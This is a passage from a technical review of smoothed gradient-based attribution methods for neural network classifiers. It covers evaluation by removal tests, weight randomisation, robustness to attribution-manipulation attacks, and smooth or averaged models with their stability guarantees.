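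| Ranking | ResNet50, keep (higher is better) | ResNet50, delete (lower is better) | Swin-T, keep (higher is better) | Swin-T, delete (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3% | 43.3% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Raw gradient | 36.4% | 32.7% | 49.7% | 54.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 34.0% | 22.6% | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.9% | 25.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |
| Expected gradients | 51.1% | 25.2% | 67.8% | 50.4% |
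| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 57.6% | 22.3% | 69.3% | 38.5% |

SmoothGrad comes last in both "keep" columns but first or second in both "delete" columns. Adding noise to integrated gradients improved all four results. Averaging over noise therefore clearly helped whenever the ranking ignored signs or the scores included the distance from a baseline. The share of pixels removed also affects the results. With 90% removed, keeping SmoothGrad's top pixels gave 27.3% on Swin-T, against 8.0% for random pixels.

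Integrated gradients alone did slightly worse than random in the "delete" test on Swin-T. Cai and colleagues suggest that interactions between features cancel along the integration path and that adding noise restores them. In their example, (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both features score 0. But the gradient of this function is linear, so averaging it over symmetric noise still gives 0, and the example doesn't explain why noise helped.

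They also judge the tests partly by whether integrated gradients outperforms other methods, as they expect from theory. Results from a test chosen this way are weak evidence that integrated gradients is better.

### Why clustered deletions do well

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a network can often infer a missing pixel from those around it. For example, a model might add the first and third pixels in a row of four, (p, p, q, q). Its gradient is (1, 0, 1, 0). Deleting the two top-ranked pixels leaves one copy each of p and q, so a retrained model can still compute the sum. If an attribution wrongly ranks the first two pixels highest, deleting them removes both copies of p, and the attribution gets a better ROAR result.

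Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random deletion, neither of which used any information about a model, on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half of each image was deleted as scattered pixels, but only 28% when the deleted half was a single randomly placed rectangle.

They then blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three deletion rates, a slight Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such confounds. An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), found that smoothing its own method's maps made them perform as well on CIFAR-10 as those of two methods whose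 maps were already smooth.

Blurring an attribution map without using the model can't add information about the model. Song and colleagues prove that a map can lose all such information and still score better on ROAR. In their example, the label equals the first of two coin flips, and the original attribution shows which coin a model relies on. A fixed attribution that always ranks the first coin highest contains no information about the model, but it can score better because ROAR then always deletes the coin that determines the label.

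Still, blurring can make a noisy estimate more accurate, as averaging repeated measurements does, so the 76 improvements may not be merely artefacts of the test. The random rectangle is better evidence of a bias because it doesn't depend on any model. Song and colleagues also measured how fragmented each method's deleted area was, and this measure alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. However, methods that correctly find whole objects would also have less fragmented maps.

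The bias could help SmoothGrad, whose maps are usually less grainy than raw gradients, but it probably doesn't explain all of SmoothGrad's gains. The largest gain in the table was on a transformer, and on another transformer, ViT-B16, smoothing reduced the grain by less than 1%. A useful control would blur the raw gradient until its deleted area was as connected as SmoothGrad's, and then compare the two.

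Clustered deletions can also do well in ordinary removal tests, often called pixel flipping, which don't retrain the network. Suppose a network with max-pooling computes f = max(x₁, x₂) + max(x₃, x₄), and we explain its output at (1, 0.9, 1, 0.9). The raw gradient is (1, 0, 1, 0), and deleting its two top pixels lowers the output only from 2 to 1.8, because the remaining pixel in each pair then sets the maximum. Deleting the first two pixels removes a whole pair and lowers the output to 1. The clustered ranking does better here because of how the model combines pixels. The raw gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes to the input, but deleting a pixel is a large change.

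SmoothGrad has mixed results in tests without retraining. It did better than the raw gradient in the ResNet50 experiments by Muzellec and colleagues, but worse than integrated gradients in those by Myana and colleagues.

### Keeping features and deleting them

Two tests of faithfulness can also disagree when neither is flawed. Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They compare infidelity with two measures for explanations that select a few features. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the selected features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are removed.

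Redundancy alone can make sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree. Let f(a, b, c) = max(a, b) + 0.4c, which outputs 1.4 at (1, 1, 1), and suppose an explanation may name only one feature. The output is 1 with a alone and 0.4 with c alone, so a is the better choice by sufficiency. But removing a changes nothing, because b keeps the maximum at 1, while removing c lowers the output by 0.4, so c is better by comprehensiveness. Cai and colleagues' "keep" and "delete" tests differ in the same way, and also in how they treat signs.

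In a case study by Shanklin and colleagues, a US bank proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons that lenders must give when they refuse credit. The law and the purpose of giving these reasons justify some of the procedure's choices but leave others open. ROAR (remove and retrain) falls outside Shanklin and colleagues' framework because it changes the model as well as the inputs.

### Randomising the weights

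An attribution that explains a trained network should change if random numbers replace the network's weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested this by comparing the attribution maps from before and after randomisation. Some methods behaved like edge detectors, outlining the same objects whatever the weights. Guided backpropagation is the best-known method whose maps change little.

Yeh and colleagues applied the randomisation test to smoothed attributions, randomising only the final layer of a ResNet-50. The table gives the average rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation, so a lower value means a larger change. "Square removal" is the attribution with the least infidelity when the shifts black out random square patches.

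| Attribution | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Square removal | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Smoothing made the signed maps slightly more sensitive to the weights and the absolute maps slightly less sensitive, so the test gives little reason to prefer either the raw or the smoothed gradient.

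The high correlations between absolute maps needn't mean that the attributions are wrong. A classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. If there were only one feature, changing its weight from 1 to −1 would reverse every sign in the gradient but leave every absolute value the same, and both gradients would be exact. With many features, new weights also change the absolute values, but pixels that strongly affect many features tend to keep large gradients. We should therefore expect absolute maps to stay similar when only the last layer is randomised.

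Sampling error complicates the comparison in the other direction, because two noisy estimates correlate weakly even if the network hasn't changed. Yeh and colleagues see the low correlation of 0.28 for square removal as support for the idea that low infidelity goes with faithfulness, but this attribution comes from random samples. Correlating two runs on the trained network would show how much of the low value is due to noise.

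Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement. A map of random numbers generated from the network's weights would change completely when the weights were randomised, but it wouldn't explain anything.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes comparing the backward calculations instead of the final maps. It represents an attribution as a distribution over paths from the output back to the pixels, and measures the distance between the distributions for two networks. This distance separated trained networks from randomised ones even where their maps looked alike. Two networks can have identical maps but different paths because a map keeps only the total for each pixel. For example, one network might pass a pixel's signal through unit A while another passes the same signal through unit B.

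### Resemblance to a different network

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) asked whether smoothing makes one network's attributions look like another's. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist small image changes designed to fool it. The two networks differ considerably. The ordinary one classified 75.59% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, and the resistant one 56.25%. The resistant network's gradients also showed the outlines of objects even without averaging.

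Bansal and colleagues measured the structural similarity between the ordinary network's SmoothGrad map and the resistant network's raw gradient on 1,735 photographs that both networks classified correctly. Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images. As the number of noisy copies rose from 0 to 800, the similarity grew to about 1.4 times its original value. A similar pair of GoogLeNet networks and two other similarity measures showed the same trend. Guided backpropagation raised the average similarity more, from 0.239 to 0.377.

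Bansal and colleagues warn that such methods may mislead users by making different classifiers look alike. SmoothGrad could produce this resemblance in two ways. Using 50 noisy copies of the input instead of none replaces the original model's gradient with an estimate of the smoothed model's gradient. Increasing the number of copies from 50 to 800 only reduces the sampling error in that estimate.

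Reducing the sampling error can by itself raise the similarity considerably. Suppose SmoothGrad's limit has a correlation of 0.4 with the other network's map, and the sampling error at 50 copies varies as much across the pixels as the limit does. The correlation is then 0.28 at 50 copies and 0.39 at 800, although the smoothed model is the same. Bansal and colleagues also found that the ordinary network's maps at 50 and 800 copies differed, pixel by pixel, over five times as much as the resistant network's did, so sampling error in the ordinary network's maps was probably substantial.

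The resemblance is less surprising if we treat SmoothGrad as an explanation of the smoothed model, because that model and the resistant network both respond less erratically to small input changes than the ordinary network does. The resemblance is misleading if someone takes the map to show how the ordinary network responds to tiny changes and concludes that this network is as hard to fool as the resistant one.

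Similar maps don't show that the smoothed and resistant models compute similar functions. Guided backpropagation produced a stronger resemblance without averaging the model over noise, and the maps may look alike only because they trace the same object. A direct test would compare the outputs of the smoothed ordinary network and the resistant network on the same altered images.

### When people know what to look for

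The human study by Yeh and colleagues came closer to having a known answer about which part of the input each classifier used. They checked that one classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption by testing both on each part alone. The classifier trained to use pictures was right 90% of the time with only the picture and 50% with only the caption. The caption classifier was right 98% of the time with only the caption and 50% with only the picture.

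Each of the 16 participants judged both classifiers from four kinds of attribution.

| Attribution | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Least infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

With 32 answers per method, these percentages correspond to 15, 16, 17 and 28 correct answers. SmoothGrad had about a third less infidelity than the raw gradient but only one more correct answer. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit, since the standard error of a percentage near 50% is about 9 points. But it does show that one attribution can have considerably lower infidelity than another without making a simple fact about the model noticeably easier to see.

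### Smoothed attributions under attack

An attacker may try to change an attribution while keeping the picture looking the same. *On Smoothed Explanations* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) tested methods that smooth either the attribution or the model's decision surface. Smoothed attributions mainly resisted additive attacks, which add a small amount to each pixel. An attacker could still manipulate them by combining additive and non-additive changes. Smoothed attributions were better than the raw gradient in some settings and worse in others.

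SmoothGrad's stability bound may explain why additive attacks are easier to resist. It limits how much the expected attribution can change per unit of distance between two inputs, measured in pixel values. Changing each of 100 pixels by 0.1 moves the input a distance of 1. A sideways shift is a non-additive change, and shifting a row of 100 alternating black and white pixels by one place changes every pixel by 1, the full range, which moves the input a distance of 10. The bound then allows the attribution to change ten times as much, even though a person might not notice the shift. Yeh and colleagues' max-sensitivity figures are for small random pixel changes, so they don't cover such shifts either.

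## Making the model itself smooth

If a model's gradient changes slowly as the input changes, it is a stable attribution without smoothing. It also describes the deployed model rather than a smoothed surrogate. This is the favourable case in Tan and Tian's theorem, where a stable model gives stable explanations. Developers can aim for it by changing the network's activation functions, changing how they train it, or basing decisions on the model's average output over noisy or partly hidden inputs.

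### Swapping in softplus only to explain

Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βz))

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly. Between z = −0.1 and z = 0.1, the slope rises from 0.00005 to 0.99995 if β is 100, which is almost as abrupt as the jump in a ReLU's slope. If β is 1, it rises only from 0.475 to 0.525.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) found in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that barely visible changes to a photograph could make its attribution resemble that of a different photograph, while the network's output stayed almost the same. The attack worked on six attribution methods. Their defence, β-smoothing, keeps the trained ReLU network for predictions but replaces every ReLU with softplus when computing attributions, leaving the weights unchanged. A β of about 1 worked well.

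They prove that, in a softplus network, the direction of the gradient changes by at most βC per unit of distance between two inputs with the same output. The distance is measured along the surface of inputs that share this output, and C depends on the weights. A lower β gives a tighter bound, and the bound becomes infinite for ReLU, which is the limit of softplus as β goes to infinity. In their experiments, β-smoothing resisted attacks about as well as SmoothGrad, even when the attack targeted the smoothed attribution directly. β-smoothing needed one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50.

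The result is still the gradient of a surrogate, because the softplus network doesn't make the predictions. For a single ReLU unit, β-smoothing equals SmoothGrad with a noise distribution very close to a Gaussian. Dombrowski and colleagues prove this equivalence only for one layer, and it fails for two. Two ReLUs in a row with weights of 1 compute the same function as one ReLU, so SmoothGrad gives ½ at x = 0 in both cases. β-smoothing gives ½ for the single unit but ⅓ for the pair, because the first softplus outputs ln 2/β at x = 0, and the second has a slope of ⅔ at that input. The surrogate therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes.

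*Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces ReLU with softplus for another purpose, to obtain second derivatives, and relies on this changing outputs and attributions very little, which is reasonable when β is large. But a replacement that hardly changes the attribution at any input can't make it much more stable. The change is larger at β = 1, where a softplus unit outputs 0.69 for an input of 0 and a ReLU outputs 0. Such differences can build up from layer to layer.

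### Training with softplus

If a network is trained with softplus units and keeps them when it is used, its raw gradient explains the model that makes the decisions. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* compares small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette with ReLU and with softplus at β = 0.9. The softplus network's raw gradient had an explanation gap of zero and an expected frequency of 0.202 (again scaled by 10⁴), making it less grainy than the ReLU network's raw gradient (0.390) and SmoothGrad map (0.286).

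The researchers stopped training each network once it reached 60% validation accuracy. This makes the comparison fair, but both networks were poor classifiers for a ten-class dataset. When the researchers removed the cap and trained for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks were less accurate. They see this as a trade-off of limiting fast variation. They also note that standard starting weights suit ReLU better, so some of the loss may come from the initialisation rather than smoothness itself.

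Adding Gaussian noise to the training images had almost no effect on the grain, while training with batch normalisation made it considerably worse.

A smooth activation function doesn't guarantee a smooth network, because training can undo it by changing the weights. For a positive weight w, writing β as a subscript,

softplus_β(wx) = w × softplus_βw(x)

A unit with β = 0.9 and an incoming weight of 10 therefore bends as sharply as one with β = 9 and an incoming weight of 1, and a smaller outgoing weight can restore the output's scale. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) accordingly assumes that the weights stay the same size when it argues that lowering β makes explanations more stable. It also recommends weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and extends its argument to ReLU networks. In those networks, weight decay can shrink the jumps in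 the gradient but not remove them, because the slope of ReLU(wx) still jumps from 0 to w at x = 0.

### Adversarial training and curvature penalties

Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. This rewards stable predictions, which is not quite the same as rewarding stable gradients. For instance, halving the output of the striped function halves its response to any change, but its gradient still flips, now between (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The jump is half as long, yet the relative importance of the two features still reverses completely.

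*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) penalises curvature instead. It adds a term to the training loss proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input. This eigenvalue is the fastest rate at which the loss's gradient changes as the input moves in any direction.

Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, the class scores have no second derivatives. The loss still has some, because it converts the scores into probabilities, and these are what the penalty measures. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is

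p(1 − p) ‖w₁ − w₂‖²

where p is the probability of the first class, and w₁ and w₂ are the gradients of the two scores. If ‖w₁ − w₂‖ is 4, the eigenvalue is 4 at p = 0.5 but only 0.16 at p = 0.99. The network can therefore lower the penalty by becoming more confident, and the formula doesn't register the kinks between linear regions at all. Whether the penalty stabilises attributions has to be settled by experiment.

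Wang and colleagues attacked the attributions for 500 CIFAR-10 images. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty made every attribution method they tested harder to manipulate on nearly all their measures. It did about as well as adversarial training and sometimes better. IG-NORM, an earlier method that regularises integrated gradients during training, resisted the attacks best, but it made training much slower and the model much less accurate.

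### Blurring the network's feature maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. Their theoretical argument uses a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w · x), whose gradient is H′(w · x) times w. If the second derivative of H is at most K in absolute value, the gradient changes by at most K‖w‖² per unit of distance between inputs. K is β/4 for softplus and has no finite value for ReLU.

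This supports the general link between curvature and stability, but it leaves out the most important kind of instability, in which the model starts relying on different pixels. That can happen only in deeper models. The gradient of a one-layer model always lies along w, so curvature can change its length but not the ranking of the pixels by absolute score.

After the network's first block of layers, a Gaussian filter blurs each feature map and a learned layer mixes the blurred maps. The network then adds the result to the unblurred originals, so fine detail can still get through.

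Bhusal and colleagues trained three networks on each of three datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They compared attributions on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. Relative output stability, a measure that Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues proposed, is the proportional change in an attribution divided by the change in the model's output. The removal score is the fall in accuracy on the ROAD removal test. Both rows are for the raw gradient.

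| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, relative output stability (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, removal score (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
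| CIFAR-10, removal score | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette, relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Imagenette, removal score | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made attributions more stable when the researchers added noise to the image, and the smoothing block improved this further. Yet adversarial training worsened relative output stability on all three datasets. These findings are compatible because relative output stability divides the change in the attribution by the change in the output, and adversarial training reduces both. Suppose a perturbation changed the attribution by 20% and the output by 2 before adversarial training, and by 10% and 0.5 afterward. Both have become more stable, but the ratio has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. A worse ratio therefore doesn't clearly show that the explanation is worse.

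Smoothing recovered about two thirds of the lost relative stability on Fashion-MNIST and four fifths on Imagenette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. The kind of filter also mattered. On Imagenette, replacing the Gaussian blur with a plain local average gave 2.52, better than ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, the same replacement made integrated gradients less stable than they were under adversarial training without a filter.

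The removal scores suggest that smoothing did little harm to faithfulness. The raw gradient's score rose slightly on two datasets and clearly on Imagenette, while integrated gradients scored slightly worse with smoothing on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette. Comparing these scores across networks is risky, though, because any attribution will tend to score higher on a network that loses accuracy easily when pixels are removed.

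The main drawback was lower accuracy. Adversarial training reduced it by about 10 points on the two easier datasets and by 25 on Imagenette, where smoothing lowered it by another 4. However, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on maliciously altered images rose from 5% to 54%. Ordinary training reached 96.3% on Imagenette, so the 60% cap in the softplus comparison was very low, although the networks had different architectures.

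Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated raw-gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 on a five-point scale. Their ratings for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training with smoothing. Their ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. When they saw the three maps side by side, they chose the smoothed network's map 58% of the time.

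These ratings measure people's opinions of the maps, not whether those people learned anything true about the networks. The trust ratings are a reason for caution because the network people trusted least was the most accurate, by about 10 points on both datasets.

### Letting the averaged model decide

SmoothGrad converges to the gradient of the smoothed model f_σ, and a developer can deploy f_σ itself. The system runs the original network on many noisy copies of each input and uses the average output. This is randomised smoothing, which researchers developed as a defence against small malicious changes to the input.

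The defence provably prevents sufficiently small input shifts from changing the averaged model's decision. If the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, Stein's lemma limits the slope of f_σ to about 0.4/σ. When the top class leads the next one by m, closing the gap takes a shift of at least 1.25σm, even if one score falls and the other rises at the maximum rate. With a lead of 0.6 and σ = 0.25, no shift shorter than about 0.19 can change the class. The guarantee does not extend to the original network's decision.

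Wang and colleagues prove that if the original output never exceeds F in size, the averaged model's gradient changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance. Unlike the bound of 0.8G/σ, this one holds however steep the original network is. But it is weak, because the averaged gradient can't be longer than about 0.8F/σ. Two such gradients therefore never differ by more than about 1.6F/σ, and the theorem adds information only for shifts shorter than about 0.8σ. With σ = 0.25, changing every entry of a 150,528-entry image by just 0.0005 moves the image about that far.

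**Whether an averaged attribution is exact or approximate depends on which model makes the decisions.** For f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) at x = 0, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.05 predicts only about a fifth of the rise in f when x rises by 0.01. But the output of the smoothed model f_σ rises by 0.012, as predicted. The averaged attribution is the deployed model's raw gradient only if f_σ is the model deployed.

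The averaged attribution has to match the average that the system uses:

- If the system averages probabilities, the attribution must average the gradients of the probabilities, not of the scores that the network converts into them.
- If the system counts votes, the gradient is 0 at almost every noisy copy, although the share of votes does change with the input. The formula E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ² still works in that case, because it needs only the votes.
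- If the system averages a limited number of copies, using the same noise for the prediction and the attribution gives the exact gradient of the average that produced the output.

The same holds for a system that averages the outputs of several models trained separately on the same data, because the average of the models' gradients is the exact gradient of that average output.

### A guarantee for selected features

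*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) smooths a classifier by randomly hiding features instead of adding noise. The smoothed classifier averages the original classifier's outputs over many random masks, which keep each feature with probability λ and set the others to zero. The explanations are sets of selected features, such as the top quarter according to SHAP.

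Revealing or hiding one feature changes the averaged output for any class by at most λ. The feature matters only when the random mask keeps it, which happens with probability λ, and then the output can change by at most 1. If the smoothed classifier sees only the selected features and its top class leads the second by m, adding up to m/(2λ) more features can't change the class. With a lead of 0.6 and λ = ⅛, the limit is 2.4, so any two features are safe to add. Since m can't exceed 1, λ has to be ½ or less to guarantee that adding even one feature is safe.

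A second guarantee starts from the complete input. It uses the lead there, and allows the removal of up to m/(2λ) unselected features.

This is a different property from the stability of an attribution vector. The theorem guarantees that adding a few features to the selection, or removing a few from the complete input, won't change the smoothed classifier's predicted class. It doesn't guarantee that a slightly altered photograph will get the same scores or the same selection. It holds for any selection, even a random one, so it can't show that the selection is a good explanation. Xue and colleagues note that selecting every feature is trivially stable. They separately require the selected features alone to produce the same class as the full input, which is a modest test of faithfulness.

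Adding noise to the masks wouldn't work as well. A mask value of 0 hides a feature, but if the noise changes that 0 to 0.3, the classifier receives part of the feature. Multiplying the mask by random zeros and ones avoids this because a value of 0 stays 0.

For ImageNet, Xue and colleagues divided each photograph into 64 patches. With λ = ⅛, the basic theorem protects against at most four added patches, or 6% of the image, though they describe extensions that cover more. When they searched for changes that would alter the class, it often stayed the same with up to half the patches changed. This suggests that the guarantee is conservative, although the search could have missed changes that would alter the class.

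The guarantees were stronger for removing patches from the full photograph than for adding them to the selection, because the original classifier receives more patches at a time from the full photograph. When λ = ⅛, it receives on average eight patches from the full photograph and two from a selection of 16.

Computing the average exactly with independent masks would mean trying all 2⁶⁴ combinations. Xue and colleagues avoid this by making the masks depend on one another, so that only 64 masks are possible while each patch still has probability λ of staying visible. One prediction then takes 64 runs of the original classifier. Smoothing also lowered accuracy. The drop was larger for ResNet50 than for the two transformers they tested, and it grew as λ fell.

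### EnsembleSHAP

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, explain another averaged model, the random subspace method. It shows a base model many random subsets of k out of the d features, such as words in a text, and takes a majority vote. The score of feature i is

αᵢ = (1/k) × P(the subset contains feature i and the base model votes for the predicted label)

Each subset that votes for the label thus divides its vote equally among its k features, so the scores sum to the label's share of the votes. Suppose there are three features, k is 2, and the base model votes yes exactly when the subset includes feature 1. Two of the three possible subsets then vote yes. Feature 1 scores ⅓, and features 2 and 3 score ⅙ each, for a total of ⅔.

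The example also shows a weakness of the scores, which give features 2 and 3 half as much credit as feature 1 although the base model ignores them. Wang and Jia prove that the scores rank features in the same order as Shapley values of the ensemble would, so users can rely on the ranking more than on the size of the scores.

Their security guarantee concerns an attacker who changes at most T features and so changes the ensemble's label. Only subsets that contain an altered feature can switch their votes, so altered features tend to gain credit for the new label. The theorem therefore gives a minimum number of altered features that must appear among the e highest-scoring ones. This guarantees that the attribution will expose part of the attack, but the attribution may still change. Because the calculation relies on sampled subsets, the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, 99% in the main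 experiments. It weakens as T grows and strengthens as e grows.

The theorem doesn't cover attacks that change the explanation but not the label. Wang and Jia cite other theoretical research on that problem, including *Pixel-level certified explanations via randomized smoothing* (Anani and colleagues, 2025). A certificate of this kind that comes from averaging attributions guarantees only that the average is stable.

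In one experiment on film reviews, deleting the 10% of words that EnsembleSHAP ranked highest changed the ensemble's label for 60% of reviews, compared with 30% for Shapley values and 6% for LIME. However, Wang and Jia applied the other two methods to the base model, because applying them to the ensemble could take a million runs for a single text. Part of the difference may therefore come from explaining the base model instead of the ensemble.

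EnsembleSHAP adds only about 0.03 seconds, since it reuses votes the ensemble has already collected. The ensemble takes most of the compute, running the base model 1,000 times per text in this experiment. Wang and Jia used 10,000 runs for the security guarantee.

### Decisions the old model already made

A smooth replacement can't explain the decisions of the model it replaced, even if the two agree on all the available data. Suppose features a and b, such as two records of the same income, are always equal in the data, and the old model outputs a. If a developer retrains the model with weight decay, the penalty favours spreading the weight over both features, so the new model outputs (a + b)/2.

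The two models give identical outputs on every past case. Their raw gradients are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and each is perfectly stable and exact for its own model. Suppose the old model rejected an applicant because one record was too low. The new model's attribution suggests that correcting either record would have helped equally, but only an attribution of the old model can show that correcting b would not have changed the old model's output.
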